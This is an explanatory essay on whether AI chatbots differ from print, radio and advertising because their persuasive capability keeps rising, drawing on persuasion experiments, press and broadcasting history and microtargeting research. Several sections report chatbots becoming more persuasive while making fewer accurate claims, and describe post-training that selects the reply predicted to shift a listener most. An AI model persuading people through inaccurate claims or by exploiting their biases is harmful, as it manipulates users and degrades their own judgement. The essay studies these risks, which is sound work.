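# AI as a Medium Whose Persuasive and Epistemic Capability Keeps Improving

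## Why continued improvement might set AI apart from print and radio

Print, radio and television are media, or technologies through which people receive information and argument. Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots are a newer medium, and people often look to the history of older media, above all print, to predict how chatbots will affect public life. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) draws guidance for AI from the printing revolution. In the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2024), the media theorist Jeff Jarvis also finds crucial lessons in that history, and no reason to fear the new technology. One objection to this use of history is that the printing press stayed roughly the same after its invention, whereas AI systems become more persuasive and more knowledgeable with each release. If that is right, the habits people develop to protect themselves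 against one release may not work against the next.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts that in the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk in the Venetian lagoon, complained to the Doge that printers were flooding the market with cheap, indecent material. By the 1510s print also spread news quickly. The blog post *As long as we have means of communication, there will be disinformation* says that Luther's words were in print in London seventeen days after they became public in Germany, but that pamphlets also carried tales of a flying mermaid and an invented account of a crusader siege. A reader who had bought the mermaid story could learn what such pamphlets looked like and who sold them. On the view that continued improvement sets AI apart from print, that knowledge stayed useful because the next year's pamphlets came off the same kind of press and worked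 on readers in the same way.

The version of OpenAI's GPT-4o available in late March 2025 was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though both had the same name. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested both on British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. A conversation with the August version moved political attitudes by 8.62 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation with the March version moved them by 11.76. Someone who had judged how far to trust GPT-4o by talking politics with the August version would, less than eight months later, be relying on experience with a less persuasive version.

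### Persuasion, manipulation and influence

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether or not anyone intends the change. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately leave out intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2022 and came to believe it was sentient, which Google had not intended.

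*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Both produce text likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate a person by playing on their emotions, without creating any false belief.

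El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Chatbots are a harder case because a conversation can look like rational persuasion, with every reason open to inspection, even when many of the reasons are wrong. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Experiments of this kind measure how much people's views changed without separating rational persuasion from manipulation, so the measured effect may include both.

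Authors use terms differently, which can make them seem to disagree when they don't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues use "influence" as the most general term, including coercion and exploitation.

The argument about AI needs to distinguish persuasive capability from influence. Persuasive capability is the effect a system can produce when people attend to it under test conditions. Influence is the change it actually causes in the world, which also depends on how many people it reaches, whether they pay attention, how long the effect lasts and who is arguing the other side. A rise in capability therefore doesn't prove a rise in influence. Simon thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention.

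Epistemic capability, which is how well a system finds, checks and explains what is true, does not necessarily improve along with persuasive capability. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. This is an imperfect measure of epistemic capability because the researchers had instructed both versions to persuade people, and a model may be more accurate when a user just asks it a question.

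### What changes when a model changes

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of a word should come next. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit that text. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, contrast a language model with an index, which points to a source the reader can look up. A language model instead blends patterns from across its training text into a finished answer.

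The next stage is post-training, further training that shapes how the model behaves. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two forms aimed at persuasion. In one, they trained models to imitate conversations that had proved persuasive. In the other, the system drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, a second model predicted how far each would shift the listener, and the system sent the one with the best score. Prompting is simpler and leaves the model itself unchanged. A prompt is text the model receives during use, such as an instruction to tell stories or cite evidence.

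A model generation is a round of newly released models that replaces the previous one, now often within months. *The LLM arms race* (Kim, 2025) describes a frantic pace of releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba. A new model need not be larger than the one it replaces. The two versions of GPT-4o were of equal scale, as far as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could tell, and differed only in post-training.

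### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with a common design, and the GPT-4o figures are typical. Participants rate their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100 and explain their view in writing. A random draw then decides who talks to a model with instructions to persuade them and who goes into a control group that has no such conversation. In the British experiments the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then rates the same statements again, and the persuasive effect is a subtraction:

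persuasive effect = average rating afterwards among those persuaded − average rating afterwards in the control group

If the people who talked to the model end at 61 on average and the control group ends at 51, the effect is 10 points. The control group is needed because people may shift a little just from thinking about the issue twice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything else. The ratings from before the conversation make the estimate more precise. Some studies use a stricter comparison, called an active control. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so that any effect of simply chatting with a machine cancels out.

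Every such number carries some chance error, because a different sample of people would have given a slightly different result, and a confidence interval indicates how large that error might be. In the 2026 experiments, AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 0.8 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

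In the 2025 experiments, among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, ten times more computing power in training was associated with an estimated gain of 0.32 points, with a 95% Bayesian interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Given the statistical model and the data, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range, so the result is compatible with a modest gain, a modest loss or no change. Neither a Bayesian interval nor a confidence interval accounts for the possibility that paid volunteers in a survey behave differently from voters at home.

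Percentage increases in persuasiveness are easy to confuse with changes in points. Instructing models to argue from facts made them 27% more persuasive than simply instructing them to persuade, but this raised the effect only from 8.34 points to 10.60. An average effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other. Simon illustrates a ten-point shift with a man who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer and still preferring white wine. The average also depends on who is included. Across the conditions of the 2025 experiments, it was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 for those who had disagreed at the start, so two studies with different audiences can report different effects for equally persuasive models.

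### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier media had roughly fixed capabilities once invented.
2. Societies adapted to those media because the target held still.
3. AI's persuasive and epistemic capability rises with each model generation.
4. AI will pass human persuaders and outrun adaptation.

Conclusion: lessons from earlier media do not carry over to AI.

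Burtell and Woodside make a similar argument, though they compare AI with human persuaders rather than with print or radio. They write that people have learned over thousands of years to handle one another's worst flaws through law, social norms and markets. AI systems may change so quickly that new kinds of failure appear before anyone has time to work out a response.

Historians can check Premise 1, but only after someone decides what counts as a medium's capability. Qadri and colleagues distinguish the consequences that follow from a technology's mechanism from those that depend on people's choices. Print's mechanism delivered thousands of identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also needed translators and the protection of local princes. A medium's capability may well look fixed if it is only what the mechanism makes possible, but the question is much more open if it includes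 everything that writers, publishers and advertisers later learned to do with the mechanism.

Premise 2 claims that societies adapted to earlier media because those media stayed stable. The historical record shows, at least in outline, that societies adapted, but the cause is difficult to test because nobody can rerun history with a printing press that kept improving rapidly. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the intuitive case for the premise in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, the transcript of a public conversation from October 2024. He argues that humans are extremely adaptable but need time, and that AI moves faster than they do. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, argues that writing, print, the telephone and the internet all set off similar alarms, and that because people and institutions adapted every time, we should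 have less confidence in the next alarm. Both sides accept that adaptation happened, but they disagree about whether it required a stable medium.

Premise 3 is the most clearly empirical of the four, and experiments like those above can test it. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz describes an observed tendency for models to become more persuasive as they improve. But the premise covers both persuasive and epistemic capability, which need to be measured separately, and its claim about "each" generation is stronger than the argument requires. If one generation were slightly less persuasive than its predecessor, the premise as worded would be false even if the overall trend were still upward.

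Premise 4 forecasts that AI will outrun society's adaptation and that it will surpass every human persuader, but either could happen without the other. A system could outrun adaptation while still being less persuasive than a good canvasser, if people's defences developed slowly enough. It could also surpass every human persuader and then stop improving, which would give societies the fixed target that premise 2 requires. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early analysis by Barnes, gives reasons for and against the forecast. Persuasion suits machine learning because the interactions are short and feedback is plentiful, but evolution should have made people hard for an untrusted stranger to manipulate, so easy gains may be scarce. AI outruns adaptation if it improves faster than people and institutions adapt, so the quantity to watch is the adaptation lag, the gap between what a medium can do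 now and what they are prepared for.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is conceptual. Qadri and colleagues complain that people who call AI a new printing press seldom say which property they are comparing: the scale of distribution, the upset to established authorities, or the speed of cultural change. The argument from continued improvement does specify a property, whether the medium's capability stands still. That limits the argument to lessons that worked because capability stood still. The conclusion as stated also requires that all the lessons of print and radio worked for that reason, and the four premises don't include this claim.

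Other writers distinguish AI from earlier media on grounds that don't depend on continued improvement. Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write new commentaries on it, and he concludes that AI is an agent while the press was a tool. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* argues that AI differs because it can stand in for inference itself, while earlier tools only stored or transmitted the results. If AI development stopped tomorrow and the world kept today's chatbots for a century, they would still write commentaries and draw inferences. Both arguments would therefore still hold, but the argument from continued improvement would lose its third premise.

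## Did print and radio have fixed capabilities?

A medium can improve in at least six ways, and premise 1, that earlier media had roughly fixed capabilities once invented, may be true of some and false of others:

- cost per copy, or what a sender pays to put a message in front of one more person;
- speed, or how soon people can receive a message after someone has composed it;
- reach, or how many people can receive it;
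- fidelity, or how closely what arrives matches what the sender sent out;
- targeting, or how well a sender can give different messages to different people;
- persuasive effect per exposure, or how far one reading or hearing moves the average person's attitude.

Experiments on chatbots measure persuasive effect per exposure. The other five bear on influence more than on persuasive capability.

### The hand press and the price of books

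The press that Gutenberg used around 1450 had two upright timbers and a wooden screw, which drove a flat plate down onto paper laid over inked type. *A Short History of the Printing Press* (Hoe, 1902) compares it to the cheese and linen presses of medieval houses and reports no material change for about 150 years. Around 1620 the Amsterdam printer Willem Blaeu steadied the plate and fitted a better lever. Printers then used much the same machine until the end of the eighteenth century.

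The hand press's speed hardly changed either. Frankfurt's printing rules of 1573 put it at about 240 sheets an hour, and the seventeenth-century English printer Joseph Moxon wrote of a "token" of 250 sheets, which two men printed on one side in an hour. The historian James Moran, quoted in History of Information's *200-250 Sheets per Hour Remains the Standard for Hand-Press Output*, thought 200 a more reasonable average because the rate would drop towards the end of a twelve-hour day. None of these figures predates 1573, so the estimate for Gutenberg's time relies on the similarity between the presses used then and later. Even Earl Stanhope's press of about 1800, the first made entirely of iron, raised the average only from about 200 sheets an hour to about 250, according to History of Information's *Earl Stanhope Invents the First Completely Iron Hand Press*.

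Books nevertheless became much cheaper. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In a later article for LSE, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold found that prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7% a year after adjusting for changes in content, format and illustration. Over a hundred years, prices falling at those rates would drop by about 91% and 82%. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) notes from the same data that 200 pages cost weeks of wages at the start and much less than a day's wages later.

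Prices could keep falling on an almost unchanged press because much of a book's cost lay elsewhere. Setting the type costs the same whether the printer makes one copy or a thousand:

cost per copy = cost of setting the type ÷ number of copies + cost of paper and presswork for one copy

Suppose that setting the type costs 100 florins, and paper and presswork cost 1 florin a copy. A run of 100 then costs 2 florins a copy, and a run of 1,000 costs 1.10. Print runs did grow between 1450 and 1600, according to figures from Dittmar that Our World in Data reproduces. Competition also lowered prices. Dittmar and Seabold found that book prices in a city fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered.

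The workshops also had spare capacity. Racket's *What the archives say about rates* gives figures from the Cambridge University Press around 1700, where two compositors, the men who set the type, averaged about 5,700 and 5,600 ens a day (an en is roughly one character). A third averaged about 10,600 a day over five weeks. The historian D. F. McKenzie thought each man's output depended mostly on what he was content to earn.

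Reach grew as prices fell. Our World in Data quotes an estimate by Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden that Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, think that lower prices and higher literacy probably explain the growth after 1450. Higher literacy was a change in the readers rather than in the press. Targeting also improved, though crudely. Almost all the first printed books were in Latin, but by the late 1500s printers were selling both popular and scholarly books in local languages, and printers who could no longer compete on price alone offered different kinds of book.

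### Steam and rotary presses

The hand press was fast enough for books and a few small periodicals. But according to the 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, easier transport and the great events of the 1790s created a demand for news that printers could not meet at 250 or 300 impressions an hour. On 29 November 1814, *The Times* of London printed an issue on two steam-driven machines by the German inventor Friedrich Koenig. Its owner, John Walter, had installed them secretly in a neighbouring building because he feared his pressmen would smash them. According to History of Information's *John Walter Secretly Prints the First Issue of "The Times"*, he kept the pressmen waiting that night by telling them to expect important news from the Continent.

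*The Times* reported that the new machine printed 1,100 sheets an hour, whereas Hoe gives 800. According to the Linda Hall Library, Koenig's earlier press of 1812 made about 800 an hour, and Walter stipulated 1,100 when he ordered his own, which likely explains the gap.

Later presses replaced the flat bed of type with a revolving cylinder. In the machine that Hoe's family firm introduced in 1846, a central cylinder carried the type, and four to ten smaller cylinders pressed paper against it. A boy at each smaller cylinder fed in about 2,000 sheets an hour. Printers then learned to cast a whole page as a curved metal plate, so a newspaper could run several presses from one setting of type. In 1865 William Bullock of Philadelphia built a press that printed from a continuous roll of paper.

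| Date | Press | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1450s to about 1800 | Wooden hand press | 200 to 250 sheets, one side |
| 1814 | Koenig's steam press | 800 to 1,100 sheets, one side |
| 1846 onwards | Hoe's type-revolving press | 8,000 to 20,000 sheets, one side |
| 1870s | Hoe's first roll-fed press | 12,000 to 18,000 complete papers |
| 1887 | Hoe's "Quadruple" | 48,000 eight-page papers |
| 1891 | Hoe's "Sextuple" | 72,000 eight-page or 90,000 four-page papers |

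The *New York Herald*, which bought the 1891 machine, estimated that a hand press of 1829 made at most 125 complete newspapers an hour. By those figures, output per press rose 720-fold in about sixty years. Both figures slightly favour the new machine, because Hoe was writing about his own firm's products, the *Herald* was boasting about its purchase, and presses ran slower in daily use. The 1870s model could print 18,000 papers an hour but averaged 12,000.

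Premise 1 is therefore false as a claim about the cost, speed and reach of print over its whole history. It is much closer to true for the first 350 years, at least for the speed of the press. Those years include the Reformation and the first laws on printing, so Europeans did much of their adapting to print while press speeds barely changed.

### Did print fix texts?

Fidelity is harder to judge than speed, and historians have disagreed about it. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print fixed texts. Scribes added new mistakes with every copy, so a text drifted further and further from its original. A printer could correct a text from one edition to the next, and scholars in distant cities could discuss the same page, table or diagram. One of her examples is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could compare rival printed star tables and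 see that both were wrong.

Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early readers could not take any of this for granted. Pirates reprinted books with changes, and printers corrected pages during a run and then bound old and new sheets together, as they did with Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623. Tycho himself set up a printing house and a paper mill on his island to control what appeared under his name. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the observations of John Flamsteed, England's Astronomer Royal, against his wishes. Flamsteed later obtained 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of them. Johns argues that readers came to trust print because printers, booksellers, authors and learned societies spent generations building reputations and punishing offenders.

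In his interview with the World Economic Forum, Jeff Jarvis gives a similar reason for the early distrust. Anybody could print a pamphlet, its origin was unclear, and people relied more on those they knew.

Johns has the stronger case on trust, because nothing in a printed sheet could prove who had written it or whether it was true. Exact copying spreads errors as well as facts. In 1631 the royal printers in London published a Bible that left the "not" out of "Thou shalt not commit adultery." But Eisenstein's argument still explains something that reputation can't, which is how a careful author with an honest printer could put nearly identical tables in front of colleagues all over Europe. No workshop of scribes could do that at the same price.

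If Johns is right, print became more reliable over two or three centuries in which the printing press barely changed. Premise 1 then holds for the press itself, but not for print together with the people and institutions that made it trustworthy.

### Radio from one station to many formats

Radio equipment improved much sooner after its invention than the printing press had. When the Pittsburgh station KDKA broadcast the American presidential election results in November 1920, it used a 100-watt transmitter. By 1934 WLW in Cincinnati was using 500,000 watts, and people heard it across much of the country. Regulators made it return to 50,000 watts in 1939. National networks began in 1926 with NBC, which linked stations by telephone line and let one speaker address the whole country at once. The share of American households with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to just over 80% in 1940.

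Edwin Armstrong patented wide-band FM in 1933. It removes most of the static heard on the older AM radio by varying the frequency of the radio wave instead of its strength. FM also improved fidelity and made room for more stations. The first commercial transistor radio, the Regency TR-1 of 1954, fitted in a pocket, so people could listen to broadcasts in places where they would not have carried a set with valves.

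Broadcasters meanwhile worked out what to put on the air. In 1922 the New York station WEAF sold a property company about ten minutes to praise its apartments, and sponsors later moved to short spots and whole serials. Speakers began to use a conversational tone instead of talking as if to a full hall. In his "fireside chats", which began in 1933, Franklin Roosevelt spoke as if he were explaining banking to a family in its living room. After television took the evening audience in the 1950s, many radio stations chose one kind of music and one kind of listener, which let advertisers choose listeners by age and taste.

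Whether a medium's capability seems fixed depends partly on whether a new technology such as television counts as a separate medium. Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2017), in *How the medium shapes the message*, studied tens of thousands of biographies of famous people, mostly from Wikipedia. Cities that adopted printing early produced more famous scientists and artists, while countries with more radios and televisions produced more famous performers and athletes but no more scientists. The printing result is firmer because the study uses a city's distance from Gutenberg's Mainz to separate the effect of the press from other advantages. The broadcasting result is a correlation, although it accounts for population and national income. If each technology favours its own kind of content, the capability of "the mass media" jumps every few decades when they are treated as a single medium, but radio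 and television look like two fairly stable media, one after the other, when they are counted separately.

### German radio under two governments

A medium's effect on public life can change without any change in its equipment. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse access to radio, using local signal strength to measure access. Signal strength depends on the location and power of the transmitters and on the hills in between. Local voters chose none of these, so a link between the signal and the vote is more likely to reflect what people heard.

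The Weimar government began broadcasting political news that favoured it, and Nazi support then grew more slowly in areas with radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his government turned the broadcasts into Nazi propaganda for the election of 5 March. Radio helped the Nazis in that campaign. The two dates are 34 days apart, too short a time for better transmitters or receivers to explain the reversal.

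The study also found that listeners' own views mattered. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had been strong for centuries, and backfired where it had been weak. Radio also did not decide the outcome by itself. The Nazi share of the national vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, while the government still controlled the news.

The influence of print also varied among cities with the same kind of press. Dittmar and Seabold found that Protestant ideas spread further in German cities where several printers were competing just before Luther's challenge to the Church in 1517.

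The German case weakens one use of premise 1. By 1932, a listener could have learned how far to trust radio news under the Weimar government. Within weeks of the Nazi takeover in 1933, that experience was a poor guide, although the radio set was the same. Even if a medium's technology stays fixed, its reliability can change when new people take control of it.

### How long adaptation took

Rules for print and radio arrived at very different speeds.

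| Adaptation | Date | Time since the medium arrived |
|---|---|---|
| The archbishop of Mainz requires approval for books translated into German | mid-1480s | about 35 years after Gutenberg's press |
| The English crown requires a licence for books in English | 1538 | 62 years after England's first press |
| Britain passes the first copyright statute | 1710 | 234 years after England's first press |
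| American newspaper editors adopt a national code of ethics | 1923 | 219 years after the first regular American newspaper |
| The BBC becomes a public corporation under royal charter | 1927 | just over 4 years after its first broadcast |
| The US Radio Act sets up a licensing commission | 1927 | about 6 years after KDKA's election broadcast |
| US regulators require broadcasters to air opposing views | 1949 | about 29 years after the same broadcast |

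Rulers licensed printers early because they wanted to control what people read. Protection for authors took much longer, and in England it came only after Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. A statute of 1710 gave the author of a new book fourteen years of exclusive rights, renewable once. American broadcasting law came quickly because broadcasters needed it. In 1926 the government lost its authority to assign wavelengths, stations changed wavelength and increased their signal strength as they pleased, and listeners heard several programmes at once.

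These dates record when someone adopted a rule, which may be long before the rule worked, so they understate how long adaptation took. They also only partly support the idea that societies adapted because the medium stayed the same. The first copyright statute came during a long period when the hand press changed little. But American editors wrote their code after presses had been getting faster for a century, and Congress passed the Radio Act while broadcasting power was rising from KDKA's 100 watts to WLW's 500,000. The editors' code required accuracy and impartiality, which a newspaper can practise at any printing speed, and the Radio Act let a commission grant or refuse licences as stations changed.

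### Copying and composing

Persuasive effect per exposure is the hardest of the six to trace, because there were no randomised experiments on early media such as the pamphlets of 1520. It is therefore uncertain whether the average page or broadcast became more persuasive over the centuries, but the machines' role is easier to judge. In 1814 *The Times* described Koenig's press as an "unconscious agent" that inked the type, took in the paper and delivered the printed sheet. Compositors still set every letter by hand, from words that someone had written. Hoe remarked in 1902 that modern presses would bewilder Gutenberg, but that he would find virtually the same type ready for his Bible.

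Better machines could help a persuader indirectly. Stanhope's iron press gave printers more force for woodcuts, and a picture may move a reader when the text does not. FM made a voice clearer. A fast press let an editor answer a rival the next morning. In each case the machine delivered the message sooner or in better condition, but a person still composed it. WLW at full power could carry a dull speech across half the country, but the extra power did not make the speech more interesting.

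So premise 1 holds only in a narrow form. Cost, speed and reach improved enormously, and fidelity and targeting improved somewhat, but in 450 years no press or transmitter gained the ability to compose an argument. Only the people who wrote the words could make them more persuasive, and advertisers in particular worked at that for generations.

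## Advertising, voter targeting and recommender systems as persuasion that kept improving

Once advertisers could count the replies to each advertisement, they could systematically improve their wording. American mail-order firms were doing this by the early twentieth century. Political campaigns later applied similar methods to voters, and online platforms automated them. All three use a feedback loop in which they send a message, measure the response and use the result to choose the next message. If such loops made persuaders steadily more effective, AI is not the first means of persuasion to improve after it was introduced, and even the narrow form of premise 1 needs qualifying.

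### Coupons and copy testing

Claude Hopkins, in *Scientific Advertising* (1923), described how American agencies tested advertisements with keyed coupons. Each coupon offered a sample or a booklet and carried a code showing which advertisement it came from. The agency then calculated each advertisement's cost per returned coupon.

In one of Hopkins's examples, a man selling a five-dollar article was paying 85 cents for each reply to his advertisement. A second writer offered an advertisement he thought was better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's advertisement brought in replies for two years at an average of 41 cents each. At 250,000 replies a year, the volume Hopkins mentions, the first advertisement would cost $212,500, the second $3.55 million and the third $102,500. The advertisements ran at different times, so some of the gap between 85 and 41 cents may come from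 the season or the readership, but these are unlikely to explain the 35-fold difference between $14.20 and 41 cents.

Hopkins used the cost per customer in his final comparisons because a reply did not always lead to a sale. For goods sold in shops, where no coupon came back, agencies compared sales in different towns. He believed that this testing had turned advertising into a science with fixed laws, and that only people and products remained uncertain. That would have left advertisers little to learn about their craft after 1923, but he also wrote that mail-order advertisers often found their own judgement wrong nine times in ten, so they had good reason to keep testing.

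### A/B testing

The A/B test is the online version of the coupon test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) describe the method in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments.

1. The company chooses a measure of success. Microsoft's search engine Bing weighs revenue against signs of satisfaction, such as how often people come back, because revenue alone would favour filling the page with advertisements.
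2. Software assigns users at random to two groups and keeps each user in the same group on every visit.
3. One group sees the existing version (A), and the other sees a version with one change (B).
4. The software records what both groups do and calculates the difference.
5. If the difference is too large for chance to be a likely explanation, everyone gets the better version, and the next idea has to beat it.

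In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. Nobody thought much of the idea, and nobody tried it for more than six months, until a developer did because it was easy to code. Revenue rose by 12%, which was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change produces a gain that large only once every few years.

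Testing also yields less as a product gets better. About a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, but in heavily optimised products such as Bing and Google the share was 10 to 20% for some measures. Experts were still mostly wrong about what would work, nearly a century after Hopkins. The Bing result is also limited evidence about persuasion, since a longer headline may bring more clicks without changing anyone's opinion of the product.

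### Whether better craft made advertising more effective

Economists usually measure the effect of advertising by its elasticity:

advertising elasticity = percentage change in sales ÷ percentage change in advertising

An advertising elasticity of 0.1 means that a firm that advertises 10% more sells about 1% more. Short-term elasticity measures the effect on sales in the same period, and long-term elasticity also includes the effect on later sales.

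Published averages of advertising elasticity have fallen. In 1984, Gert Assmus, John Farley and Donald Lehmann statistically pooled the results of earlier studies and found an average short-term elasticity of 0.22. Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011), in *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity*, pooled 872 estimates from studies published between 1960 and 2008 and found an average of 0.12. They described elasticity as relatively stable over four decades in that working version, but reported a decline in the journal version.

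The early figures were probably too high, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that advertising became less effective while advertisers were getting better at testing it. Firms advertise most when they expect to sell most, which makes advertising look more powerful than it is, and researchers are more likely to publish a clear positive result than a null one. *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) collected 538 estimates from 40 studies. Their simple average, the measure earlier researchers had used, was a short-term elasticity of 0.09. After correction for selective publication, the same data gave elasticities of 0.0008 in the short term and 0.03 in the long term, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

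It is hard to establish whether advertising became more or less effective as these methods changed. Korkames and colleagues think it became more effective, partly because internet advertising, the newest medium, had the highest elasticity in their main analysis. But the internet's advantage almost disappears when they widen the sample to 1,096 estimates. Their estimated trend is also tiny, at 0.00004 a year, which comes to 0.002 over fifty years, although they give the total as 0.02.

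Television advertising, by contrast, may have become less effective since the 1980s. Between 1982 and 1988, researchers used cable systems to show different amounts of advertising to randomly chosen households, and found an average elasticity of sales to advertising of 0.05 for established products. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands of packaged goods and found a mean of 0.023 and a median of 0.014. At 0.023, doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1.6%. This study had no random assignment and relied on accidents in how firms buy airtime, while the older experiments had at most about 3,000 households each, so the difference is only weak evidence of a decline.

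There is therefore no good evidence that a century of better craft made the average advertisement more effective. However, elasticity can miss an improvement because it measures what a firm gains from more advertising, while Hopkins was comparing different advertisements for the same product. If competing brands all improve their advertisements together, their gains may cancel out, and each new advertisement also competes with more of the others. Audiences may also resist, as Hopkins warned when he wrote that a visible attempt to sell creates matching resistance.

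Many advertisers also had poor feedback on whether their ads worked. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of the brands they studied lost money on an additional week of television advertising. They suggest that some managers relied on inflated estimates, and that others feared for their careers if advertising turned out to be unprofitable. A mail-order firm would almost certainly have noticed such a loss, because fewer customers would have sent back its coupons.

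### Voter files and Cambridge Analytica

Political campaigns in the United States begin with the voter file, a database built on the official register. The register lists people's names, addresses and which elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. In some states it also lists their party. Commercial firms add telephone numbers and consumer data. A campaign surveys a sample of the people on the file, looks for patterns that connect their answers with their records, and uses those patterns to give everyone else a score, for example a 70% chance of supporting the candidate. Microtargeting means using these scores to choose which message each small group receives. Canvassers' notes and new surveys improve the scores.

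The boldest claims for microtargeting came from Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then for Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential race. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said that year that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Some of its data came from a quiz app by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

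Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018 over the misuse of its users' data, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users of the app that collected the data. The evidence that the firm was unusually persuasive is much weaker. After examining its seized computers, the Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and that some of its own staff had doubted their accuracy. The firm said it had not used personality profiles in Trump's general election campaign. Nobody has published a randomised test of its advertisements, so there is no reliable estimate of how many votes they changed, if any.

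Matching messages to personality can have some effect. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that in Facebook campaigns reaching 3.5 million people, advertisements matched to personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untargeted ones. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had influenced who saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Knowing about the targeting doesn't seem to protect people. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues added a pop-up warning to political advertisements tailored to personality, but the advertisements kept their advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

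### What experiments found about political persuasion

In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on how campaign contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect in general elections was zero. They did find effects when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contacting people long before election day also had an effect, but it faded. *On or off topic?* attributes the result to voters having heard so many campaign arguments by election day that one more message can do little.

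A small average effect could still hide large effects on particular people, whom microtargeting aims to find. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such effects during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new sample of Americans either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked about the candidates. They tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in all.

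On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The largest effect in any week was 0.432 points on the five-point scale, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which correct several of the paper's numbers but leave its conclusions unchanged. Conversations with GPT-4o had roughly seven to ten times the average effect of these advertisements, but they lasted nine minutes and were about policy issues, on which opinions are often weaker than opinions of Trump or Hillary Clinton.

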